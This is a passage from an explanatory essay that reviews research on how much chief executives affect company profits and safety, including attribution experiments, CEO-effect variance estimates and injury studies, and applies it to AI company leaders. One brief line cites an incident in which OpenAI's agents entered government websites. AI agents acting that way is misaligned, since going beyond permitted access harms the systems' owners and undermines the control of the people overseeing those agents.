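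The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a sharper asymmetry in how people judge what a company's boss *meant* to do. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit, and the programme goes ahead and does the harm. In the other, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

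Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar split in a second experiment about an army officer and his soldiers. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the blame harmful leaders deserved at 4.8 on average and the praise helpful leaders deserved at 1.4.

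The result held up when Richard Klein and a large team repeated the chairman story with several thousand people for *Many Labs 2* (2018). The gap was at least as wide as in the original study. The project replicated only about half of the 28 well-known findings it tested.

Researchers disagree about how to explain Knobe's result. Knobe thinks that moral judgement shapes what people count as intentional. Edouard Machery (2008) thinks that the explanation is how people view costs, and tested this with a story that had no moral content. A man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop learns that it now costs a dollar more, says he doesn't care, and buys it. About 95% of people said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the smoothie came with a free commemorative cup instead, only 45% said that he got the cup intentionally. People seem to think that someone who accepts a cost to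 get something has chosen the cost, but that someone who gets a free extra hasn't chosen the extra.

On Machery's reading, the asymmetry isn't much of a bias, because the chairman really did accept the harm in exchange for the profit. Whether or not it is a bias, the asymmetry concerns how much the chairman has to answer for. It doesn't show that people overstate what leaders cause, because the chairman in the story makes the decision himself. An AI company might release a model to make money, knowing that it will help criminals break into hospitals and help hospitals repair their systems. If Knobe's pattern carries over, the chief executive will get a good deal of blame for the break-ins and hardly any thanks for the repairs.

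### Paid and dismissed for luck

Unlike students filling in questionnaires, who have little reason to be careful, boards of directors can lose their companies a lot of money by getting the cause of a result wrong.

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether chief executives are paid for gains they could not have produced. Their clearest case was the American oil industry between 1977 and 1994, when the price of crude swung widely and no American chief executive had much influence over it. They estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could predict, then checked whether the chief executive's pay followed that predicted part. A board that paid only for what the executive had done would ignore that part, but pay rose with these lucky gains about as much as it rose with performance in general. They got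 similar results when they measured luck by exchange rates and by the performance of the rest of the industry.

This looks like the error from Weber's game, made with real pay, but Bertrand and Mullainathan explain it differently. They found less pay for luck at well-supervised companies, and each additional large shareholder on the board reduced it by roughly a quarter to a third. They concluded that executives with weak boards more or less set their own pay, and that a good year is a convenient time to raise it. If so, companies could pay executives for luck without anyone misjudging what caused the results.

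Paul Oyer (2004) gives a more innocent reason why executives' pay rises with luck. When oil prices rise, every oil company wants experienced managers, and a board has to pay more to keep its own. The raise is rational even if the board knows that its chief executive did nothing to deserve it. But Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn (2006) found that pay rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck, which is harder to explain by competition for managers.

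Dismissals are a better test, because executives don't choose to be fired. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, collected 3,365 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1993 and 2009. They separated the part of a company's performance that it shared with its industry from the part that was its own. Boards should disregard the shared part, because a slump that affects the whole industry isn't obvious evidence about one person. Yet when an industry's performance fell from the top tenth to the bottom tenth, the probability that a board would force out its chief executive doubled.

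Some dismissals after a slump may be sensible. A slump can expose weaknesses that a boom hid, and a company may need a cost-cutter where it used to need a salesman. Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen (2013) modelled chief executives and companies as matches that can stop fitting when an industry changes. In such a model, executives can lose their jobs after industry shocks without being wrongly blamed. A board may also want to be seen to act, as companies often do after accidents. Still, boards pay executives more for good luck and dismiss more of them after bad luck, and misattribution would explain both, while executives' greed would explain only the pay.

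Quigley and Hambrick (2015) look at the same behaviour over a longer period. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, Americans came to see chief executives less as figureheads and more as the people who drove results. Chief executives' pay rose to several times that of other senior managers, and boards became much quicker to dismiss them. The common explanation is that Americans overestimated how much leaders matter, a tendency known as the romance of leadership. Quigley and Hambrick propose instead that chief executives had gained more influence over results, in which case much of the extra attention was deserved.

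### From invented companies to AI companies

None of these experiments used an AI company, and most were about profits or sales. Some of their findings apply to AI safety better than others.

AI companies meet the conditions that Meindl thought encourage romantic explanations, because their results are extreme and outsiders can't see most of what causes them. The public is also distant from the people in charge. Bligh and Schyns suggested in 2007 that distance should make the tendency stronger, because people who work with a leader see the leader's constraints, but they knew of no test of the idea at the time.

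The leaders in the experiments had very little power. Weber's leaders gave one speech, whereas Amodei co-founded his company, hired many of its senior people and announced the November delay himself. A reader who thinks Amodei matters a great deal at Anthropic may be jumping to the same conclusion as a participant in Weber's game, and may happen to be right. The experiments are a reason not to trust such judgments, but only data on real companies can show how much of the results are due to the leader.

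Safety successes are also harder to see than profits. Companies report profits as a number, but a good year for safety consists mostly of things that didn't happen, such as break-ins, and it is hard to credit anyone for preventing them. If people attend to extreme outcomes, the ones they notice in safety will mostly be bad. Together with the evidence that blame reaches more senior people than credit does, this suggests that people who misjudge AI executives will more often blame them too much than credit them too much. An announced sacrifice such as Anthropic's delay is an exception, because the public could see it.

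The vignettes also differ from real life because experimenters wrote the explanations and had no stake in them. Hammond and colleagues recount a study by Sun Hyun Park and James Westphal (2013), who surveyed and interviewed chief executives and journalists. White male chief executives were more likely to tell a journalist that another company's chief executive was to blame for its poor results if that executive was a woman or from a racial minority, and white male journalists were then more likely to report that explanation. Competitors in AI also give the press explanations. Musk has publicly accused Altman of dishonesty for years. Whether or not the accusation is right, Musk gains if readers believe it.

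The finding that chief executives are paid for luck applies to AI companies more easily than the finding that they are dismissed for industry slumps. Investment has poured into the whole industry and raised the value of every founder's stake, including those of founders who made poor decisions. A board can dismiss a chief executive for an industry slump only if it has the power to, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and OpenAI's board reversed its one dismissal of a chief executive within days.

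Weber's game is a fair model of the voluntary pause that Altman discussed with his staff in September 2026. The industry slows down only as much as its least cautious company, just as a group in the game does only as well as its least hard-working member. With five companies, on the simple assumptions used above, each chief executive would have to be about 84% sure of each of the others before pausing made sense. A real pause is harder than the game, because a company that carries on alone may gain by it. If such a pause collapsed, the obvious explanation would be the character of whoever proposed it or broke it, even if the same people could have kept an agreement between two companies.

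## How is a CEO's share of results measured, and how large is it?

Researchers estimate the CEO effect with methods called variance decomposition. They collect the profits of hundreds of companies over fifteen or twenty years and record who was CEO each year. Then they calculate how much of the variation in profit is associated with the CEO, and how much with the year, the industry and the company.

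Published estimates of the CEO effect on profit range from almost nothing to nearly 40%, and much of that variation comes from differences in method. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, got 16.3%, 20.4% and 38.5% for the same companies using three methods.

### Dividing up the differences

Most studies use return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns. They treat each company's return in each year as a sum:

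return = overall average + year + industry + company + chief executive + remainder

The year part is how much better or worse companies did that year, for instance because of a recession. The industry part is lasting differences between industries, such as the high margins of drug makers, and the company part is lasting differences between companies in the same industry, such as the strength of one drug maker's patents. The chief executive part is how much better or worse the company did under one person than it usually did. The remainder is everything else, including luck.

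In a made-up example, two companies in the same industry each have two successive chief executives, who serve two years apiece. The example ignores the effect of the year.

| Company | Chief executive | Return, first year | Return, second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adams | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| A | Brown | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| B | Clark | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | Davis | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The average of all eight results is 6. Variance, the usual measure of how much numbers differ, uses squared distances from the average, and here the squares add up to 112. They divide as follows:

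- Company A averages 9 and Company B averages 3, so each company is 3 points from the overall average. Eight results times 3² makes 72, or 64% of the total.
- Each chief executive's average is 1 point from the company's average. Eight times 1² makes 8, or 7%.
- Each single result is 2 points from its chief executive's average. Eight times 2² makes 32, or 29%, which is the remainder.

The CEO effect here is 7%, but it would be 71% if the researcher had begun with the chief executives instead of the companies. The chief executives' averages are 4, 2, 2 and 4 points from the overall average, which accounts for 80 of the 112. The companies would then explain nothing more, because anyone who knows that Davis was in charge also knows that the company was B.

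The same thing happens with real data. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, analysed 1,399 American companies between 1993 and 2012. When they entered chief executives into the analysis last, as is usual, the year accounted for 2.5% of the differences in return on assets, industry for 9.3%, the company for 25.8% and the chief executive for 18.0%. When they entered chief executives first, the chief executive's share was 52.8%, almost exactly the sum of the industry, company and chief executive shares in the usual order.

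Researchers usually add the chief executive to their statistical models last, after factors such as industry and company. Hambrick and Quigley defend this order by arguing that a chief executive influences the surroundings less than the surroundings influence the company. That is reasonable for a manager who takes over an old steelmaker, but less fair to a founder, who chose the industry and built the company, because much of the founder's work is then attributed to the company. Researchers also leave out companies that had the same chief executive throughout the study period, since the data can't separate that person's effect from the company's.

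### The first estimates

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor introduced the method in 1972. They studied 167 large American companies between 1946 and 1965 and found that leaders accounted for 14.5% of the differences in return on sales, which is profit as a percentage of revenue. The title "chief executive" was rare then, so they counted a change of leader whenever a company got a new president or chairman. Quigley and Hambrick think this almost certainly added a good deal of error.

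Lieberson and O'Connor were ambivalent about whether 14.5% was a lot. Hambrick and Quigley quote them as warning that people who emphasise leadership may overlook far more powerful influences, but also as concluding that leadership does matter. Later scholars used the study to support opposing views. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik wrote in 1978 that industry and the stable features of organisations "dwarfed" the effect of administrators. Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors gave consistent evidence that individual leaders make a difference.

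Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared companies in three countries over 15 years. They expected chief executives to have less effect where national values, ownership and boards left them less freedom, and found a much smaller effect in Japan than in the United States. Among the American companies, the chief executive accounted for 13.4% of the differences in return on assets, the company for 19.1%, industry for 11.8% and the year for 3.6%. Together these explain 47.9% and leave 52.1% unexplained. Quigley and Graffin give 47.9% as the unexplained share, but this is evidently a mistake, since Quigley and Hambrick give 52%.

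Crossland and Hambrick also analyzed their American data with a different statistical technique, maximum likelihood estimation, and got a CEO effect of 30.4%. Hambrick and Quigley think that figure is probably too high because the technique doesn't account for each chief executive belonging to a particular company.

### How much of it is luck?

The management scholar Markus Fitza argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that all these studies had a more basic flaw because they credited chief executives with the effects of chance. A company's profits go up and down for many reasons, and a few lucky years raise the average of whoever is in charge. Good and bad luck even out over a long enough period, but Fitza said the average chief executive now lasts only four years, which may not be long enough (Carrier Management, 2015).

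Fitza tested this by keeping the real list of companies, industries, years and chief executives but replacing the profit figures with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The chief executives had no influence on these numbers, so the CEO effect should have been about zero. It averaged 13.3% across 100 trials, compared with 17.7% in the real data. Fitza concluded that only the difference, between 3.9% and 5.0% after allowing for sampling error, could clearly be told apart from chance.

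A short calculation shows where the 13.3% comes from. In a set of N random numbers, every extra average that a researcher fits accounts for about 1 ÷ (N − 1) of the total variance, by luck alone. Adding the chief executives to a model that already includes the companies means fitting one extra average per chief executive, less one per company, because a company's overall average and the averages of all but one of its chief executives determine the last one. In Quigley and Graffin's sample of 20,348 company-years, noise alone should therefore produce a CEO effect of about

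(chief executives − companies) ÷ (company-years − 1) = (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,347 ≈ 11%

When Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's experiment, they got a CEO effect of 11.0% from noise. The same counting predicts that noise will give companies a share of 5.8% and industries a share of 1.0%, and both figures match their simulations. Their CEO effect was lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out chief executives who served for only one year, whose average always fits their single result perfectly. When they included those chief executives, the effect rose to about 13.0%.

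Fitza was right that the usual method finds a CEO effect where there is none. But subtracting all 13 points from the real estimate is too much, because his random data was all noise. In the real data, year, industry, company and chief executive together account for roughly half of the differences, which leaves about half as much noise for the extra averages to fit.

Adjusted R², a standard statistic, makes this correction. R² is the share of variance that a model explains, and the adjusted version reduces it according to the number of averages, p, that the researcher has fitted:

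adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 − p)

Quigley and Graffin's full model has an R² of 55.6%, but it fits 3,645 averages, and adjusting for them lowers the R² to 46.0%. Without the chief executives, the adjusted R² is 33.0%, so the adjusted CEO effect is 13.0%, compared with 18.0% before the adjustment. The same adjustment reduces the effect in the random data to zero.

Quigley and Graffin also used multilevel modelling, which treats chief executives as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much people in that population differ. If yearly returns under one chief executive have a variance of s², averages over n years will have a variance of s² ÷ n even if every chief executive is equally good. Roughly speaking, the model counts only the spread beyond that amount as a CEO effect. They found a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in random numbers.

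The multilevel figure is higher than the 13.0% partly because the older method counts some of the chief executives' effect as the company's. This happens when the researcher enters the company into the analysis first, because a company's average includes the results of its own chief executives. The amount is substantial in this sample, which has only 2.6 chief executives per company.

### Luck that lasts

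Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of a CEO's leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever method a researcher uses.

The random numbers in his original test were independent, so a lucky year did not make the next one more or less likely to be lucky. Real luck often lasts. A company may benefit from a patent for a decade, or suffer for five years from somebody else's mistake. If a stroke of luck begins and ends at about the same time as a chief executive's tenure, neither adjusted R² nor multilevel modelling can separate it from skill, because both attribute whatever stays constant during a tenure to the chief executive.

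Quigley and Graffin acknowledged that they had not accounted for this kind of luck. They gave the example of Mary Barra, who became head of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches made years earlier. They argued that such luck would make good chief executives look worse about as often as it made ordinary ones look better, so the effects should cancel out over many people.

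The CEO effect measures a spread rather than an average, and independent luck always widens a spread. Suppose half of chief executives add 2 points to their company's return and half take away 2. The variance is 4. If each of them also has, at random, 1 point of lasting good or bad luck, the results are 3, 1, −1 and −3 in equal numbers, and the variance is 5. Some good chief executives look worse, yet the measured CEO effect goes up. It would go down only if good chief executives tended to have bad luck and bad ones good luck.

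Executives who move between companies help separate a CEO's effect from luck, since luck at one company shouldn't follow a person to the next. Hambrick and Quigley describe a 2003 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed people who had been chief executive of two companies. Those whose first company had done better than expected also tended to do better than expected at the second. This is some of the best evidence that the CEO effect isn't all luck. But Alison Mackey found that only about 5% to 7% of chief executives in her sample had run more than one company, according to Quigley and Hambrick. She thought they were unusual people, hired the second time by companies that wanted major change.

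Chance may also explain part of the apparent rise in American chief executives' importance after the 1950s, described in the last section. Quigley and Hambrick put the CEO effect on return on assets at 7.8% for 1950–1969, 10.8% for 1970–1989 and 15.7% for 1990–2009. Over the same period the industry's share fell from 16.1% to 3.5%, and the unexplained share rose from 22.9% to 46.7%. Fitted averages pick up more noise when there is more of it, which could have inflated the later CEO estimates. Multilevel modelling, which allows for year-to-year noise, still gave a rise from 13.8% to 22.9%. Lasting luck could also have increased if markets became more turbulent, and neither set of figures rules that out.

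### Comparing each chief executive with the one before

Hambrick and Quigley think the usual methods understate how much chief executives matter. Their main complaint is that researchers compare chief executives with their company's long-run average, which includes the executives' own results and those of successors they may have helped or harmed.

*How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) applies Hambrick and Quigley's alternative to companies' social policies. It illustrates how the alternative differs from the usual method with three successive chief executives of one company, who serve equally long and score 5, 10 and 12 on some measure. The usual method compares the second chief executive with the company's average of 9, so she contributed 10 − 9 = 1. The alternative compares her with what she inherited, so she contributed 10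 − 5 = 5.

Hambrick and Quigley's "CEO in context" method replaces the industry's long-run average with the profitability of the rest of the industry in each year. It also replaces the company's average with two figures from just before the chief executive took over. One is the company's return on assets over the previous two years. The other is how highly investors valued the company relative to its industry, which is a rough guide to its prospects.

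They tried this on 315 American companies with 830 chief executives between 1992 and 2011.

| Method | Year | Industry | Company | Chief executive | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, chief executive last | 2.5% | 9.2% | 29.8% | 16.3% | 42.2% |
| Multilevel modelling | 2.1% | 3.2% | 24.2% | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| CEO in context | 2.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

A chief executive's measured effect can depend heavily on the baseline, as it does for Lou Gerstner at IBM. He took over in 1993, when the company was losing money, and by most accounts he rescued it. IBM's return on assets averaged 5.2% under him and 9.4% under his successor, Sam Palmisano. The usual method compares both men with the average of the whole period, so Gerstner comes out 3.7 points below expectations, in the bottom fifth of all chief executives. Compared with the performance he inherited, he comes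 out 6.0 points above expectations, in the top tenth.

Hambrick and Quigley also found larger CEO effects in industries where experts thought managers had more freedom of action. The effect was 28.3% in the least free group, 35.0% in the middle and 42.4% in the freest. The two older methods gave their lowest figures for the middle group. The experts rated computers 6.6 out of 7 for managers' freedom and steel 2.1. If AI companies resemble computer companies in this respect, the higher figures are more relevant.

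The Gerstner example is persuasive, but the method is biased in his favour. Boards often replace a chief executive after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whoever is in charge. A newcomer measured against the two worst years in the company's history will probably look good. The two inherited figures are also weak measures of the quality of a company's staff or technology, so the method may credit a chief executive with some of the benefit of running a strong company.

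Noise is a bigger problem for this method than for the older ones. Without company averages in the model, nearly every chief executive's average can vary freely to fit noise. By the same counting as before, pure noise would give a CEO effect of about 829 ÷ 4,865 = 17% in Hambrick and Quigley's sample, compared with about 11% under the usual method. Real data contains less noise than that, so subtracting the full 17 points would be too much, but the 38.5% estimate is certainly too high.

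Keller and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a much larger American sample. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, lists theirs as a successful replication because they again found a large CEO effect. The company effect was also larger than in the original study. When they used adjusted R², the CEO effect fell markedly while the other shares changed only moderately, as one would expect if noise had inflated the CEO effect. Their results also varied with company size and how long chief executives stayed.

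### The people around the chief executive

All the studies so far leave out the finance chief, the head of research and other senior executives. If these people affect results and tend to come and go with the chief executive, the chief executive's average will partly reflect their work.

*The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) covered 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers at American companies between 2004 and 2017. On average across industries, chief executives accounted for 9.8% of the differences in return on assets and the other managers for 7.4%. In one group of service industries, the other managers accounted for a larger share than the chief executives.

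Bolinger and colleagues then separated managers who had joined the top team under the current chief executive from those who were already there. The newer managers accounted for 5.7% and the others for 1.9%. The gap was wider under chief executives who had served for more than six years, with newer managers accounting for 5.4% and the others for 0.3%.

One can add the new managers' 5.7% to the chief executive's share, bringing it to about 15%, because choosing managers is part of the job. One can also read the 5.7% as a sign that people who give the chief executive all the credit are overlooking colleagues who did much of the work. Both readings fit the figures, and the choice depends on the question. For the replacement test, the new managers' effect counts at least partly as the chief executive's, because somebody else might have chosen different people. Someone deciding whom to praise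 for a careful release would also want to know about the head of safety.

These figures also have limits. A manager counts as new if they started under the current chief executive, even if the board chose them. Lasting luck may distort these figures too, because a management team that arrives just before a boom will look skilled.

### Does the chief executive's name help with prediction?

Researchers have recently tried a stricter test. A model can describe past data very well by fitting chance patterns, as Fitza showed with random numbers. To guard against this, a researcher can build the model on part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest.

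*Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, published in *Management Science*, covers 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. It redefines the CEO effect as the improvement in predictions from adding information about the chief executive to information about the company. It found no substantial improvement, and close to 100 alternative models gave consistent results.

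This is evidence against forecasting a company's profits from the identity of its chief executive. It is weaker evidence against the idea that chief executives matter, because a company's recent figures already reflect what its chief executive has done. If Gerstner had turned IBM round by 1995, the 1995 accounts would help to predict the 1996 results whether or not the forecast included his name, and he would get no credit in a test of this kind.

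The preprint *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition”*, with data up to 2024, revisits Fitza's 2014 paper using a machine learning method and describes chief executives by traits such as tenure, education and pay. The company's finances mattered most for predicting short-term results. The importance of the chief executive's traits grew until the third year and then levelled off. Leadership plausibly takes time to affect results, but pay is an awkward trait to use because boards also pay executives for luck. By contrast, Quigley and Graffin found that the CEO effect rose slightly when they compared chief executives with results one year later, and fell substantially at two and three years.

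None of this has persuaded most management scholars that chief executives are irrelevant. *The board chair effect across countries* (2019) describes a general consensus that they matter for performance, despite the disagreement about how much. The main estimates for American companies are these:

| Study | Companies | CEO effect on profit | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor | 167 | 14.5% | Return on sales; no correction for chance |
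| Crossland and Hambrick | 108 | 13.4% | 30.4% by maximum likelihood |
| Fitza, 2014 | 1,425 | 3.9% to 5.0% | 17.7% before subtracting chance |
| Hambrick and Quigley | 315 | 38.5% | Compared with inherited conditions; no correction for chance |
| Quigley and Graffin | 1,399 | 13.0% to 21.8% | Corrected for year-to-year noise but not for lasting luck |
| Bolinger and colleagues | 2,213 | 9.8% | Other top managers included separately |

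The best estimate seems to be 13% to 22% if luck is mostly short-lived. If luck lasts longer, the true figure is lower, and Fitza thinks it is close to zero. Nobody has measured how much of a chief executive's record is lasting luck, so the figures from Quigley and Graffin are better treated as closer to an upper limit than a middle estimate. The exception is founders, because these studies mostly miss founders' effect on their companies.

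### What the percentage means

These numbers are shares of the differences between results, not of the results themselves. They are easy to misread, and even the researchers sometimes do. In the University of Georgia press release *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?*, Quigley put the CEO effect at about 25% and explained that chief executives account for "a little more than a fourth of a firm's overall profit", which the calculation doesn't show. If every company earned exactly 5% every year under every chief executive, there would be no differences to explain and the CEO effect would be meaningless, however hard the chief executives worked.

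Under the simple assumptions in the last section, the CEO effect is also the best estimate of the chief executive's share of one unusually good year. For a long run of good years, the best estimate would be larger, because short-lived luck averages out.

Who runs a company can matter a lot to its profits even if CEOs explain only a small percentage of the variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, CEOs explain 21.8% of the variance in return on assets, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. The average company in the sample, excluding extreme results, earned 4.6%. If the model is right, a CEO who is better than about five in six of their peers would nearly double the profits of an average company. Even a CEO effect of 4%, roughly Fitza's 2014 estimate, corresponds to about 1.5 points, or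 a third of the average company's profit.

The percentage also depends on how much everything else varies. If demand starts to swing wildly, chief executives' share of the differences in results will shrink, even if their abilities and actions stay the same.

Attributing a share of the differences in results to CEOs also doesn't establish that CEOs caused them, because boards don't choose chief executives at random. A board may hire a cost-cutter when the company is in trouble and promote a loyal deputy when it is doing well. If the trouble would have passed anyway, the cost-cutter gets credit for the recovery. Quigley and Graffin accept that this whole line of research relies on association, though they think the results point towards a causal link.

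For AI safety, the most serious limitation of variance decomposition is that it measures only differences between companies, so it misses any factor that affects them all equally. Suppose competition made all five leading AI companies release their models three months too early. A variance decomposition of their release dates would give competition a share of zero and attribute whatever small differences remained to the chief executives. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the executives' character explains nearly everything, when competition had caused nearly all of the haste.

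Beliefs that chief executives share can hide their influence in the same way. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all decided to build very powerful AI while warning that it could be catastrophic. If that shared conviction sped up the whole industry, comparisons between their companies would not show it, and the measured CEO effect would be small even though the chief executives had mattered a great deal.

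## Do chief executives matter more for safety than for profit?

A chief executive can't choose next year's profit, because it depends on customers, rivals and interest rates. Safety seems more within an executive's control, because they can hire inspectors, slow down a production line or hold back a product. One would therefore expect the CEO effect to be larger for safety than for profit.

The closest large test of this idea concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for people other than their owners beyond what the law requires. Wernicke and colleagues chose it because they thought social conduct results from deliberate decisions, while luck distorts profit. They used scores from two firms that rate American companies for investors. One, KLD, lists each company's strengths and concerns every year in areas such as the environment, products and the treatment of employees.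 Wernicke's group subtracted concerns from strengths to get a yearly score for 819 companies under 1,199 chief executives between 1993 and 2015.

With the "CEO in context" method, which compares executives with what they inherited, they found a CEO effect of 29.8%. The other firm's ratings, called Asset4, gave 30.3%. Hambrick and Quigley had got 38.5% for profit with the same method, so at first sight chief executives matter less for responsibility. But the 38.5% includes chance, for which Wernicke's group corrected with adjusted R². Applying the same correction to Hambrick and Quigley's published figures brings 38.5% down to about 30%. The older methods also give nearly the same answer for both outcomes:

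| Method | CEO effect on social responsibility (KLD) | CEO effect on return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, corrected for chance | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Multilevel modelling | 22.3% | 20.4% to 21.8% |
| CEO in context, corrected for chance | 29.8% | about 30% |

On these figures, chief executives don't matter more for responsibility than for profit. But social ratings are much steadier than profits. By the usual method, year, industry and company leave 41.3% of the differences in ratings unexplained, and the chief executive accounts for 12.7 points of that, or about 31%. For profit, they leave 67.0% unexplained, and the chief executive accounts for 13.0 points, or about 19%. So when a company departs from its own norm, the chief executive seems to explain more of the departure in social conduct than in profit.

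Even this may give chief executives too much credit, because a rating that gradually rises for outside reasons makes each new executive look better than the last. Wernicke's group also tried the strictest method, which follows people who ran two companies. Only 48 people qualified, and the CEO effect fell to 6.8%. It rose to 15.3% when the researchers included the other chief executives of the same companies.

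Boards are another possible source of error, because a board that wants to clean up a company's reputation may change its policies and its chief executive together. Wernicke's group therefore looked separately at 359 changes of chief executive that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement. The CEO effect was 26.9%, not much lower than before. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, but the board still picks the successor and may choose someone to carry out a policy it already wants.

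### Good deeds and harms

The CEO effect was 26.5% for KLD's strengths and 21.2% for its concerns. This gap is smaller than the gaps between methods, so its exact size is unreliable, but Wernicke's group say earlier studies mostly found a gap in the same direction.

The effect of industry and year differed much more, together accounting for 3.9% of the differences in strengths and 22.8% of the differences in concerns. This makes sense, since a mining company will be responsible for more pollution than a software company, whoever runs them, while a company in any industry can sponsor a school.

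Safety largely means avoiding harm, so the figure for concerns is probably the better guide. If AI companies follow the same pattern, a chief executive's share should be larger for a voluntary promise, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, than for an incident like OpenAI's agents entering government websites. But in the experiments on credit and blame, people held senior managers especially responsible for failures, where the chief executive's measured share is, if anything, smaller.

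### From the boardroom to the shop floor

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, and BP removed its chief executive, Tony Hayward, a few months later. In HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top*, Sean Tucker, who studies workplace safety at the University of Regina in Canada, gives Hayward as an example of the belief that chief executives drive safety. But in 2005, under Hayward's predecessor, John Browne, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), the US Chemical Safety Board blamed that explosion partly on a cost-cutting decision not to replace a worn valve. Two disasters under two chief executives suggest a cause that outlasted either of them, but they don't prove it, because Hayward had been one of Browne's senior managers and may have kept his approach.

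Tucker and two colleagues tried to measure the influence of chief executives on ordinary injuries. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, surveyed 2,714 frontline employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organisations in the province of Saskatchewan. They found that influence passes down a chain:

1. Senior managers report that the chief executive puts safety first.
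2. Supervisors in the same organisation then tend to say that top management as a whole takes safety seriously.
3. Employees say that their supervisors support safety.
4. Those employees report fewer injuries.

*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016), a report for the province's workplace safety programme, is the best source for the sizes of these links and covers a larger, overlapping set of organisations. Across 65 of them, injuries that kept people off work had a correlation of −0.33 with the chief executive's commitment to safety, −0.54 with top management's and −0.47 with supervisors'. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in injuries between organisations that goes with each one's commitment, which is about 11%, 29% and 22%. The shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

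If chief executives affected injuries only through top management, their correlation with injuries should equal the product of the correlations at each step, 0.63 × −0.54 = −0.34. Tucker observed a correlation of −0.33, which fits this rather well.

With at most 65 organisations, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.5, which means a share between 1% and 28%. Minor injuries were unrelated to the chief executive's commitment. The organisations had also volunteered, and in one round 70% of the responding chief executives led organisations that had signed a public safety charter. Cause could also run the other way, since managers in a safe workplace may think better of the boss. To check this, Tucker followed 31 organisations for a year and found a correlation of −0.35 between commitment in the first year and lost-time injuries in the second, which just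 missed the usual standard for ruling out chance.

Where organisations judged their senior managers partly on safety, top management supported safety strongly even if the chief executive scored low on ethical leadership. In the group of 31, such reviews predicted the next year's injuries slightly better than the chief executive's commitment did (−0.42). However, committed chief executives are more likely to have these reviews, so they may deserve some of the credit for them. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, see the whole project as a challenge to the romance of leadership, because the chief executive's direct influence hardly extends beyond the senior managers.

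### What a childhood flood predicts

Other researchers have tested whether something in an executive's past predicts injuries. Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang identified the counties where more than 500 chief executives of large American companies had lived between the ages of five and 15, and checked which of those counties had suffered natural disasters. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, companies whose chief executives had lived through a disaster reported almost 24% fewer injuries between 2002 and 2011. The researchers controlled for factors including company size, industry, financial pressure and union strength.

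In an article for Claims Journal, the researchers say they counted only the executives in the top tenth for economic damage. They found that these executives were more likely to invest in safety programmes and reduce excessive workloads, and they suggest that living through a disaster fosters empathy.

Childhood disasters make a clever test because a board is unlikely to choose a chief executive for having lived through a flood. But people who grow up in flood-prone counties may go on to run companies in particular regions, whose labour markets and habits could also affect the results. The cut-off between moderate and severe disasters matters too, because knowing only that an executive lived through a hurricane isn't enough to predict how they will run a company. *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving* reports that chief executives who had seen disasters without extremely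 bad consequences ran more aggressive companies, while those who had seen the worst ran more cautious ones.

A chief executive's career background may also affect safety. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) found safer workplaces under "generalist" chief executives, whose skills transfer easily between companies. They attribute this to more careful hiring, lighter workloads and better information inside the company. Such executives may also be drawn to companies that are already well run.

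A figure like 24% is easy to mistake for a CEO effect, but it answers a different question. It compares the average company in one group with the average company in another, and it takes no account of how few companies are in the first group or how much injury rates differ for other reasons. The share of variance that goes with a single factor is roughly

share = (change in injuries for one standard deviation of the factor ÷ standard deviation of injuries)²

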